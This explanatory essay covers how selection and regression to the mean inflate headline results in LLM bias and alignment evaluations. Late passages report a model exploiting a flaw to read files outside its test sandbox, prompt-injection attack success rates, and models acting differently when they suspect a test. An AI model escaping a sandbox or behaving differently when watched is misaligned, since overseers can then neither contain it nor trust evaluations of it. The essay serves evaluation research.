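| 1 | 2% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 18% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 64% | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 95% | 4.1 | 1.02 |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 6.0 | 1.0 |

A reported effect of 3 points could easily come from a true effect of 2, while a reported effect of 6 is probably about right. If every true effect were the same size, an average estimate of 3.4 points would correspond to a true effect of about 2.8, an exaggeration by a factor of 1.2. This is a rough guide because the standard errors and thresholds vary between tests.

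The repeated loan searches give another rough estimate. An attribute with a 40% chance of passing a threshold of 3.4 standard errors has an exaggeration factor of about 1.3, while one with an 80% chance has a factor of about 1.1. The ethnicity bias, which appeared in two of five searches, is therefore more likely to be overstated than the gender bias, which appeared in all five. However, five searches are too few to estimate these chances well, and some may have missed the ethnicity bias for other reasons, such as the model mentioning ethnicity too often.

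### What early stopping adds

To save money, Arcuschin and colleagues tested each attribute in four to six stages and stopped when the evidence was strong enough. Stopping early inflates an estimate because a lucky run of applications can end the test before later applications, which would probably have lowered the estimate, are included. They also dropped attributes that had almost no chance of reaching significance, which favours attributes that were lucky in the early stages.

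The size of the inflation depends on the stopping rule. Arcuschin and colleagues used the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which sets a very high threshold at first. The threshold at each stage is the final threshold divided by the square root of the fraction of the data used so far. If the final threshold is 3.4 standard errors, the threshold after 200 of 2,500 loan applications is 12 standard errors, so testing of almost no attribute can stop at that stage. If the threshold had been 3.4 at every stage, testing of an attribute with a typical standard error could have stopped after 200 applications, but only if the measured effect was at least 7 points.

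The paper marks about two thirds of its results as stopped early. It gives both a p-value and a sample size for six of these, and each of the six tests had used about 60% or more of the applications. Suppose the true effect is 3 points and the estimate has a standard error of 0.8 after 1,490 of the 2,500 loan applications. The estimate has about a 25% chance of crossing the threshold at that stage, and estimates that cross it average 4.0 points. If those tests had continued to the end, their estimates would have averaged 3.6 points. Early stopping therefore adds about 0.4 points in these cases, and less on average.

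Testing the selected attribute on only the unused applications would take little extra work and give an estimate free of both kinds of inflation. When a loan test stops after 1,490 applications, 1,010 remain that were not used to select the attribute. An estimate from those would have a standard error of about 1 point.

Some of the paper's results come close to such a check. In an early screening of 200 job applications, fluent Spanish raised Gemma 3 12B's interview rate by 5.0 points. In a separate experiment on about 1,336 applications, without early stopping, a similar Spanish attribute had effects of 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points on the same model with three different sets of rewritten applications. The comparison is imperfect because the wording and temperature setting differed between the two experiments, but regression to the mean would produce a fall of this kind. Arcuschin and colleagues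 warn readers not to rely on the screening figures.

That separate experiment covered nine attributes. Four had been significant in the main search, with an average effect of 3.6 points on the models where they appeared. On Gemma 3 12B, those four averaged 1.6 points, while the five that had not been significant averaged 2.0. Attributes that were significant in the main search therefore did not tend to have larger effects on this model. Some of the fall from 3.6 to 1.6 may be the winner's curse and some is probably a real difference between models, but the experiment can't separate the two.

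Readers can add another round of selection when an audit tests the same bias in several ways. Claude Sonnet 4 has four reported gender effects in hiring, all favouring women, of 2.8, 2.8, 3.2 and 5.1 points, which average 3.5. Anyone who quoted only the 5.1 would be picking the largest of four results that had each already passed a threshold. Some of the variation could be real, since changing a first name may affect the model more than changing a pronoun.

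### Larger effects from realistic prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) is the earlier study with effects of 6 to 12 points. It started from simple hiring tests in which instructions not to discriminate had appeared to remove bias. It kept those instructions but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

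Four models showed minimal bias in the simple test, but all four favoured Black candidates, by up to 11 points, when the test included details about Meta. Across all the settings, the largest difference in interview rates was 12 points, and the biases consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

The 12-point figure is the largest across many combinations of model and setting, so it is probably somewhat too high. But selection can't easily explain the general pattern, because the researchers chose race and gender in advance, each result averages four different anti-bias instructions, and all the models shifted in the same direction when the context changed.

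They also tried to remove the bias by altering each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They used a separate set of artificial examples to find the directions in these numbers that correspond to race and gender, then set the activations to a neutral midpoint along those directions. The bias usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5 points. Regression to the mean could explain part of a drop in the single worst result, but it is unlikely to explain a drop to this level in every setting.

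The gap between the two studies is therefore poor evidence that Arcuschin and colleagues underestimated their effects. They asked models to reason before deciding, which they say reduces bias, and they excluded biases that the models mentioned. Context also matters. According to Karvonen and Marks, An and colleagues' large résumé experiment, which included job descriptions and locations, found race and gender biases of only 1 to 2%. A model's bias in hiring can differ several-fold between reasonable versions of the same test, and no number of résumés would remove this variation.

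## Headline alignment failures measured again

An alignment failure is behaviour that a model's developers or users did not want, such as flattering the user or inventing references. When researchers repeat a well-known test for such a failure, they often get a smaller result. This difference doesn't measure the winner's curse alone, because most repeats change more than the sample of prompts.

### Four ways to repeat a test

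| What the researcher tests | What a smaller result can reflect |
|---|---|
| The same model with fresh prompts of the same kind | Luck in the first sample |
| The same model with a different wording or answer format | Luck, or an effect of the original wording |
| Other models of the time | Luck, or differences between models |
| Later models | Luck, differences between models, or later training |

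To isolate the winner's curse, researchers have to test the same model again with new prompts, as the split-half tests on benchmarks do. Rerunning the original prompts would reproduce much of the error in the first measurement. The same problem limits the repeated loan searches described earlier.

When a headline bias is measured again on a later model, any drop can reflect both luck in the first measurement and real change in the model. In the forty-axis suite, the headline effect averages 6.1 points, and a fresh re-measurement of the same model averages 3.1. If the developer then halves the true bias on every axis, a test of the new model with new prompts will average about 1.5 points. A reader who compares this with 6.1 will think the developer removed three quarters of the bias, when the true reduction was half.

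Testing other models can mislead even more than re-measuring the same one. Suppose an evaluator measures one axis on ten models, whose true effects and errors both have a standard deviation of 2 points around zero, and headlines the model with the largest measured effect. That estimate averages 4.4 points. Re-measuring the same model would give 2.2 on average, and testing one of the other nine would give about zero. The others tend to look better because the evaluator picked the first model for its large measured effect.

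A change of wording is harder to classify because outsiders usually can't tell how the evaluator chose the original. If the evaluator tried several wordings and published the one with the strongest effect, a new wording would probably give a weaker effect because of the winner's curse. If the evaluator used the first reasonable wording that came to mind, a new one is about as likely to raise the effect as to lower it.

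### How much effects shrink in other sciences

Psychologists and economists have repeated many published experiments, usually with the original materials and new participants. This is roughly comparable to testing the same model with fresh prompts. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported the results of repeating 100 studies. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell by about half, from 0.40 to 0.20. In 2016 repeats of 18 economics experiments, the average effect was about two thirds of the original. In 2018 repeats of 21 social-science experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science*, it was 46% of the original.

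SCORE, the newest and largest of these efforts, covers the social and behavioural sciences. Its researchers repeated studies from 164 papers, and the median correlation fell from about 0.25 to 0.10, a ratio of 0.4.

These averages combine false positives with overstated real effects. In the 2018 project, the overall ratio of 46% describes neither group well. The 13 experiments that replicated had about 75% of their original effect on average, an exaggeration factor of about 1.3, and the other eight had almost none.

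Even in these projects, some differences have causes other than luck in the original sample. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) used AI models to reanalyse 180 studies from SCORE and compared the results with human reanalyses for about 80 of them. The human analysts reached the original conclusion in 83% of these studies, but came within 0.05 of the published Cohen's d in only 28%. They worked mostly from the original data, so sampling error can explain little of the disagreement. Analysts can reasonably choose different variables and statistical models, and these choices affect the size of an effect more than its direction.

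Researchers who study language models can easily run another thousand prompts, so their sampling error can be much smaller than a psychologist's. But they can just as easily try many conditions and report the most striking one. A ratio of one half is therefore only a rough guide to how much to discount a headline alignment result.

### Fifty findings on newer models

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested 50 widely cited findings about language models. For each finding, they ran the same setup on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026, then fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with release date.

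They measure the relative effect size, which is the fitted effect on 30 September 2026 divided by the published effect. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has disappeared. They call a finding expired if the value is 0.2 or less, even if some models still show a strong effect.

| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, inventing references, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
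| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Social biases, inventing names of software packages, obeying prompts designed to defeat safety rules |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Favouring one's own answers as a judge, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception have expired; at the overall rate of 44%, about five would have. The group is too small to show that such findings expire faster than others. Of the nine findings about reasoning, five have expired.

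The decline clearly reflects more than selection. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely invent references, though some other models still do. Even with only 200 independent references, a rate of 55% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Luck could not have turned a true rate near zero into 55%, so newer models must be better at this.

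For subtler findings, the published effect may have been too large from the start, which lowers the relative effect size even if models have not changed. The relative effect size is the share of the true effect that remains, divided by the original exaggeration factor, which gives the results below.

| Exaggeration factor of the published effect | Relative effect size if models have not changed | Fall in the true effect needed to expire |
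|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.2 | None |

Some of the 17 weakened findings could therefore describe behaviour that never changed. Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, and researchers may cite a paper more if its effect is striking. If so, the 50 published effects are more exaggerated than those in a typical paper.

Timing could help separate the two causes. The winner's curse produces a drop at the first repeat and no further decline, whereas better training should produce a decline that continues across model generations. But the oldest model in the panel dates from July 2024, well after some of the findings appeared, so the trend line for those findings starts too late to show any immediate drop.

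Testing the original model again would fill that gap. Queen and Zou include checks on whether they could reproduce the original results, which show whether a new setup matches the old one. If the original model now gave only 60% of the published effect, a later model at 50% would have improved very little. But passing such a check would not rule out the winner's curse if the check reused the original prompts, because a sample of prompts that overstated the effect by chance would overstate it again.

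The findings that grew or reversed are better evidence of real change. Regression to the mean does not explain why praise now follows users' preferences more strongly than in the original study, and it does not readily explain why an earlier preference for AI-written abstracts has become, in the fitted trend, a preference for human-written ones. However, the three strengthened findings are the extreme cases among 50, so their growth is probably somewhat overstated.

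### The retelling of these results

Queen and Zou report that within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or were much weaker. Turner (2026) overstates this in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about their work, by writing that most of the claims are no longer true after "a few months". Fewer than half expired, and those that did took more than a year on average.

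A Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, gives the average lifetime of these effects as about 16 months. The original papers date from late 2022 to late 2025. A tendency to reason at length about simple arithmetic vanished within a month and a half, while a stereotype of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

The 16-month average can include only findings that have already expired, so it leaves out the most durable ones. Findings from late 2025 have also had less than a year to expire. According to Губайловский, about 60% of the failings were still visible two years after publication, so the typical lifetime across all the findings must be longer than two years.

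The Russian report's title translates as "AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more". It combines one of the largest declines with one of only three increases. A reader would not guess from it that six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception have expired. Journalists can pick the extreme results from a study that repeats earlier tests, just as they can from the original studies.

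### Papers about old models

Many findings concern an old model by the time they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. The median model was 474 days old when the evaluation appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested a model at least a year old. In 2024, the median was 226 days for preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and 504 days for journal articles.

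Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) cites a study which found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. The study's models included GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, and Axios describes many of them as outdated. The finding may still apply to newer models, but someone has to test them to find out.

This delay also makes the winner's curse harder to measure. Once a company retires a model, outside researchers can no longer run new prompts on it. They can test only a successor, and any difference in measured bias could reflect regression to the mean, changes in training, or both. The original team may be the only people who ever have the chance to repeat the test on the same model.

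### Individual headlines, before and after

The next table lists some well-known findings with the results of later tests. The last four rows give relative effect sizes from Queen and Zou, so the original result is 1 by definition.

| Headline | Earlier result | Repeat | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o trades several American lives for one Japanese life | About 10 | 6.2 | Same model and wording |
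| The same headline | 6.2 | 1.7 | New wording states who dies |
| GPT-4o trades several Christian lives for one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 | New wording states who dies |
| GPT-4o values nationalities unequally | Clear ranking | "No preference" every time | Neutral answer allowed |
| ChatGPT invents references | 55% fake | Rare | Later models |
| Models abandon correct answers when challenged | 1 | 0.2 or less | Later models |
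| Models prefer AI-written abstracts | 1 | Below 0 | Later models |
| Models favour their own answers as judges | 1 | Above 1 | Later models |
| Models' praise follows the user's preference | 1 | Above 1 | Later models |

Only the repeat in the first row used both the same model and the same wording, but it also reused the same prompts. The headlines about the value of lives have the most informative series of repeats, because different people changed one thing at a time on a single model.

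### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between two states of the world, such as different numbers of people saved in two countries, and to answer with only "A" or "B". They presented every pair in both orders because the order often affects which option a model chooses.

From these choices they estimated how much utility, or value, a model assigns to each outcome. Each utility follows a bell curve, and the model is more likely to choose A the further A's average lies above B's. For each country they then fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

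utility = a × ln(N) + b

The slope a shows how strongly the model prefers to save more people, and b shows how much it favours that country. If two countries have the same slope, the exchange rate between them is

American lives per Japanese life = e^((b for Japan − b for the United States)/a).

For GPT-4o, the answer was roughly 10. Mazeika and colleagues also reported that the model ranked Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and called such results "deeply ingrained biases".

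The formula can turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate. Suppose a model prefers saving ten people to saving one from the same country 84% of the time, and also prefers saving one Japanese person to saving one American 84% of the time. The exchange rate is 10. If both figures were 60%, the exchange rate would still be 10, even though the model would only slightly favour Japan. This is because its answers would barely depend on how many people it would save. Dividing by a small slope inflates the exchange rate much as dividing by a small standard deviation inflates Cohen's d.

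Selection adds to the problem. The study covered 23 models and compared the nationalities of 11 countries, which make 55 pairs. Pirate Wires, an American media outlet, later highlighted the ratio of about 20 between Nigerian and American lives in the same results. Suppose a model valued all 11 countries equally and the errors in the logarithms of their measured values followed a bell curve. The gap between the highest and lowest of 11 such errors averages 3.17 standard deviations. A ratio of 20 between the top and bottom countries would then be typical if each measured value were usually off by a factor of about 2.6.

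The error from random variation in GPT-4o's answers is probably smaller than that, since the researchers collected many answers. But they asked the question in essentially one way, so the uncertainty about how GPT-4o would value lives under other reasonable wordings could be much larger.

A reader of the paper tested this with the released code. With the original wording, which offered "600 people saved" or "500 people saved", GPT-4o's rate was 6.2 American lives per Japanese life. The rate fell to 1.7 when the reader changed the prompts to state instead that the people in the other group would die.

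On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, about a quarter of the fall from 10 to 1.7 occurred before the wording changed, and the rest came with the new wording. Regression to the mean could explain the first part, but one pair of countries is too little evidence to show it, and the reader also used a slightly different method to obtain the model's answers. The order of the countries stayed the same, with Nigeria above Japan and Japan above the United States, although the differences shrank.

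Mazeika replied that the two wordings are different questions. The original was meant to show how a model values the state of the world implied by a piece of news, and that state need not include deaths in the other group. Telling the model that those people will die changes the two states it is comparing. Mazeika also agreed that models have no single utility function, and said that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

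This reply supports the measurement better than it supports the headline. A reader told that a model would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life will imagine the model deciding who survives, but the prompts that described such a decision produced a much smaller rate. The reply also limits the result to quick answers about news, given without reasoning beforehand.

Later tests suggest that other exchange rates are similarly unstable. Researchers gave five models more than a million paired choices in several settings. Changing the setting shifted the exchange rates by a median factor of about 2.5, enough to turn a rate of 10 into about 4 or 25. The models' broad ordering of kinds of outcome stayed stable, but their detailed rankings varied a great deal.

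Pirate Wires republished a rerun of the exchange-rate experiment on newer models. In it, models gave very different values to "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", although the two phrases describe the same people, so at least some of the measured preference must come from the wording.

### Allowing "no preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of nationalities arose partly because GPT-4o had to choose between countries. They compared the same 11 countries on two rating scales. One had four points, which forced the model to lean towards one country. The other added a midpoint labelled "No preference". They tested every pair three times in each direction, which gave 330 answers per scale.

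GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others when the rating scale had four points, but it chose "No preference" in every comparison when the scale had five. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so nobody can convert the change into a number of lives. They conclude that such answers depend largely on how researchers ask the question.

That conclusion may go slightly too far. Mazeika and colleagues had already observed that a model may deny any preference between countries when asked directly. A model can have a consistent preference that appears only when it has to choose, much as the chatbots in the earlier word-association tests showed stereotypes they would not state openly. The forced answers show which way GPT-4o leans when it cannot decline, even though its neutral answers show that it does not volunteer a preference. Neither result measures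 how far it would lean in a real decision.

Neutral answers are common in other models too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked for their preferences. The share of such answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. The researchers left these answers out when they ranked each model's preferences, because too many ties make a ranking impossible.

Leaving out neutral answers is reasonable for building a ranking, but it can make a preference look stronger. Suppose a model is neutral in 90 of 100 comparisons, favours the first option in eight and favours the second in two. It favours the first option in 80% of the comparisons where it isn't neutral, but across all 100 the first option leads by only 6 percentage points.

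Khan and colleagues also found large effects from changes that should not matter. They put 180 opinion-survey questions to five leading models and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the full text of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of people's average answers across countries. Someone who ran the survey once could mistake an effect of the answer format for a cultural bias.

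In a second experiment, the models rated pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. Khan and colleagues changed the rating method, the number of points on the scale, the role they gave the model, and whether it had to explain its reasons first. These four changes across six cultural values give 24 comparisons. Eleven had p-values below 0.001, so they would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

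The measured effects ranged from 0.015 to 0.77. The largest came when models had to give reasons before rating letters that differed in whether their outlook was long-term or short-term. Because it is the largest of 24, it is probably somewhat overstated too. But with so many strong results, luck can't explain the general pattern.

### Failures that depend on the test

A change in the test can also remove an apparent decline. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and many people concluded that the model was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability. Its responses to certain prompts had changed, and users needed slightly different prompts to get the same performance.

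The original test used only prime numbers. A model that nearly always answered "prime" in March and "not prime" in June would score almost 100% and then almost zero, even if it could not recognise primes on either date. Repeating the test with new primes would have given the same result, but adding numbers that are not prime would have exposed the problem.

A failure that seemed to have gone can also reappear under a new test, as sycophancy did. Queen and Zou classify as expired the habit of abandoning correct answers when challenged. But the University of Arizona's *Study*, a news release from September 2026, describes tests in which seven models gave in to misinformed pressure and argument during a conversation. According to the release, one-off exchanges might not reveal such limitations.

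The two results are compatible. Developers know the famous tests and may train models to pass them, and a model that keeps its answer after one challenge may still change it after a longer argument. Repeating the original prompts on a later model can therefore understate a failure. The winner's curse also makes the first measurement too high, so comparing the two measurements exaggerates the improvement.

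A repeated measurement can be larger than the first because the failure itself has grown. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days, after users complained that the chatbot praised even harmful ideas. According to Губайловский, the company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate approval when training the model. If a researcher had measured sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update and again during those few days, the second result would probably have been larger, even if the first had been too high.

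## Whether a safety evaluation should headline its worst result, and how to report it

An evaluator may have good reason to lead with the largest measured effect even though it will probably shrink when retested. People run safety evaluations to find serious problems, and one severe failure can matter more than good results on every other axis. If a model treats applicants fairly on 39 axes but rejects everyone of one religion, an average over all 40 would hide the problem.

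### Caution and its costs

Missing a serious problem is usually worse than a false alarm. Suppose a bias above 5 points does serious harm, and leaving one in place is 20 times as bad as fixing a bias that turns out to be minor. Fixing is then the better choice whenever the chance of a serious bias is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the measured bias on one axis of the forty-axis suite is 6.1 points, the chance that the true bias exceeds 5 points is about 8%, so the developer should fix it even though it is probably not serious.

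This argument doesn't depend on believing the figure of 6.1. Taken at face value, an estimate of 6.1 with a standard error of 2 implies a 71% chance of a serious bias. If missing a serious bias were only 5 times as bad as a false alarm, fixing it would be worthwhile whenever its probability exceeded 17%, so a developer would act on the raw estimate but not on the corrected one. Weighting missed biases more heavily than false alarms already builds in caution, and using an inflated estimate as well counts that caution twice.

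The worst result isn't always the largest number. A 1% chance of deleting a customer's database is worse than a 6-point gap in interview rates. An evaluator can multiply each effect by a weight for its severity and headline the highest product. But the weight also multiplies the sampling error, so severe axes with noisy measurements would come first too often. The evaluator should therefore shrink the estimates before weighting them.

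False alarms also cause harm. Suppose a developer adjusts the hiring model until the measured 6.1-point advantage for women disappears on the test prompts. The true advantage was about 3.1 points, so the model now favours men by about 3 points, a bias about as large as the original. Developers can also spend effort on the wrong axis, because the noisiest axes tend to rank highest.

An overstated headline damages trust when someone repeats the measurement. In the forty-axis example, nearly nine in ten headline figures come out lower the second time. A developer can then dismiss the whole finding, including the 3 points that were real, and readers may take the next warning less seriously.

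### "It happened" and "it happens 12% of the time"

Selecting the worst of many results weakens a claim that a failure occurred much less than a claim about how often it occurs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), describes a failure that occurred while an outside partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. In one of thousands of trials, the model exploited a flaw and read files outside the sandbox. That remains true regardless of how many trials the partner ran or what later tests find.

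The rate is far less certain. If there were 3,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540.

When an evaluator picks out the most frequent of many failures, the measured rate is uncertain and also tends to be too high. Suppose an evaluator tests for forty kinds of misbehaviour 50 times each, and the true rate is 4% for every kind. There is a 44% chance that at least one kind will occur six or more times, a measured rate of 12% or higher. An evaluator who then writes "the model does this 12% of the time" overstates the true rate by a factor of three. The evaluator can still correctly write "the model did this in our tests", since six transcripts show the behaviour.

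Those transcripts need checking, though. If an AI judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless transcripts, an audit of 4,100 will report about four incidents that never happened. More attempts also turn up more real failures. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 34% chance of appearing in 4,100 conversations and a 98% chance in 41,000. A more thorough evaluator will therefore find more failures in an equally safe model, and readers can't compare two lists of incidents without knowing how many attempts produced each.

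### The worst prompt among many

Some maximums are real properties of a model. When millions of people use a chatbot, someone will eventually send the prompt most likely to produce a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a much smaller test to try to predict how likely that prompt is to produce such an answer.

The forecast starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the model refuses a prompt 999 times in 1,000, that probability is 0.1%, but a single test would probably miss the behaviour. The forecast then takes four steps.

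1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts that users will send, and convert the score back to a probability.

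For example, suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

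Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Jones and colleagues consider low forecasts more dangerous than high ones because they give developers a false sense of security.

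The largest elicitation probability rises with the number of prompts because a larger set contains worse prompts. The winner's curse is a separate effect, in which the largest estimate rises because more prompts create more chances for a large overestimate. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a true elicitation probability of 1%, and an evaluator collects ten responses to each. At least one prompt will almost certainly elicit the tested behavior two or more times, so the highest estimated rate will be at least 20%.

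Sampling that prompt another 1,000 times would show whether it really has a high rate or whether the first result was due to chance, in which case the rate would fall back to about 1%. Rerunning the same prompt is the right check here because the claim is about that prompt alone. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by calculating the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the model's word probabilities, without sampling responses.

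The method assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source, so the maximum applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Another AI model wrote the test prompts to extract dangerous information. The forecasts therefore describe a determined but unsophisticated attacker, and ordinary users would rarely send similar prompts.

A low maximum failure rate across prompts doesn't guarantee safety at scale. If each prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 prompts is about 63%.

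Anthropic reports both an average and a worst case in its tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Attackers made ten attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.6%), but at least one attempt succeeded in 10 of the 110 scenarios (9.1%). The second figure is higher because it counts the best of ten real attacks on each scenario, which is what matters when an attacker can keep trying. If all scenarios had been equally vulnerable, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 26 of them, so the weaknesses must be concentrated in a few scenarios.

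No attack succeeded with safeguards on. That is good evidence, but if the scenarios are a random sample, up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to ten such attempts.

### When the correction changes the decision

A developer doesn't always need a corrected estimate. *Valuing Winners*, which studies companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the best, separates three quantities that are easy to confuse. In the forty-axis suite, the headline estimate exceeds the true effect on the same axis by 3.1 points on average, and it exceeds the largest true effect on any axis by 1.8 points. The difference, a little over 1.2 points, is the regret, or what the developer loses by working on this axis instead of the truly worst one.

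Regret depends only on which axis the developer picks, so halving all forty estimates does not change it.

Using half the prompts to select the worst axis and the other half to measure it removes the overstatement, but it makes the selection less reliable because there is less data behind it. Suppose two axes have true effects 2 points apart, and each is measured with a standard error of 2 points on the full set of prompts. The evaluator picks the axis with the smaller effect 24% of the time when selecting with all the prompts and 31% of the time when selecting with half of them.

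The correction can change the decision when the developer compares the estimate with a fixed standard or with the cost of a remedy. If it lowers the estimate from 6.1 points to 3.1, a company that retrains its model for any bias above 5 points would no longer retrain. But a correction can also add so much random error that the company can no longer tell whether the bias exceeds 5 points. *Valuing Winners* warns of this for firms that replace an existing product only when a new one is clearly better. A developer deciding whether to replace its current model with a supposedly less biased one faces the same problem.

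No method in the paper's simulations was best for every purpose. One simulation imitated a commercial testing platform where many effects were zero and the rest small, and it is probably the closest match to a bias suite. In that simulation, empirical Bayes shrinkage had the smallest typical error and the uncorrected ranking had the lowest regret. Cross-fitting was best at removing statistical bias. It selects on each half of the data, estimates on the other half and averages the two results. But with forty axes, the two halves would usually select different axes, and the average would describe neither. For a bias suite, it makes more sense to rank the axes on all the data, shrink the estimates and then measure the top axis again.

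### Choosing the safest-looking version

Developers can also select in the opposite direction, by releasing the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the lowest measured failure rate. That measurement probably understates the checkpoint's true failure rate.

Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on about 475 separate prompts each. The checkpoints' true failure rates average 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point. The lowest measured rate averages 2.9%, but the true rate of that checkpoint averages 4.6%. Choosing it would appear to lower the failure rate by 2.1 points, when the real reduction is 0.4.

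As argued earlier, understating bias is more dangerous than overstating it, because it hides a problem. Giving every checkpoint the same prompts reduces the understatement but doesn't remove it, and neither does keeping the test prompts out of the training data. The remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint on new prompts before release and publish that result, along with the number of checkpoints considered.

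Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 throughout the later stages of training and reports mainly on the final snapshot. This doesn't mean Anthropic chose that snapshot based on its safety scores. If a developer does choose a snapshot that way, readers need to know whether the published scores were measured before or after the choice.

### What developers report now

The same document contains one of the most detailed published examples of an evaluation suite with many metrics. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one AI model probes the new model in simulated scenarios and another scores the transcripts. The audit of Mythos 5.1 used about 4,100 investigations drawn from about 2,100 scenario descriptions. Anthropic lists 60 metrics, from sycophancy to help with biological weapons, and gives 95% confidence intervals. In its account of the audit, Anthropic doesn't describe correcting for the number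 of metrics or taking fresh measurements of the ones it singles out.

Its leading result is that Mythos 5.1 shows slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Claude Opus 5 but less than two other recent models. Selecting for extreme results probably had little to do with this choice of headline. In July 2026 Anthropic also led with the overall audit result, calling Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date".

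Chance affects the narrower findings more. Comparing the model with three earlier models on 60 metrics gives 180 comparisons. If the models were identical, about nine comparisons would still show a significant difference at the 5% level, though the two 95% intervals would fail to overlap in only about one. Anthropic highlights some of the larger differences, such as a fall in how often the model ignores explicit constraints. Many of these differences are probably real, because each model went through thousands of investigations, but their sizes are likely to be somewhat overstated.

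The intervals may also be too narrow. Two investigator models each explored the same conversation scenarios, so the 4,100 results are not fully independent. If both investigations of a scenario always gave the same score and the calculation ignored this, the true standard errors would be about 1.4 times the calculated ones. The intervals also don't account for mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

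Anthropic asked another of its models to review a draft of the alignment assessment. The review noted that the draft left out one borderline audit result, and Anthropic replied that it had omitted the result because it was within noise. One such omission does little harm, but doing this routinely would mean using a threshold to select which results to report. A table of every metric with its interval avoids this selection and takes almost no extra work.

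Anthropic is more open about rare failures. It gives approximate upper limits on how often several of them occur, such as fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to measure well with any feasible number of investigations.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the finding that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the next model in the series, scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness. Such a score means the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The rise from 36% to 43% would be about one standard error if the analysis covered 100 transcripts per model, and more than three if it covered 1,000.

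cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. That matters for re-measurement. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, new prompts of the same kind will reproduce the error, however many the evaluator uses.

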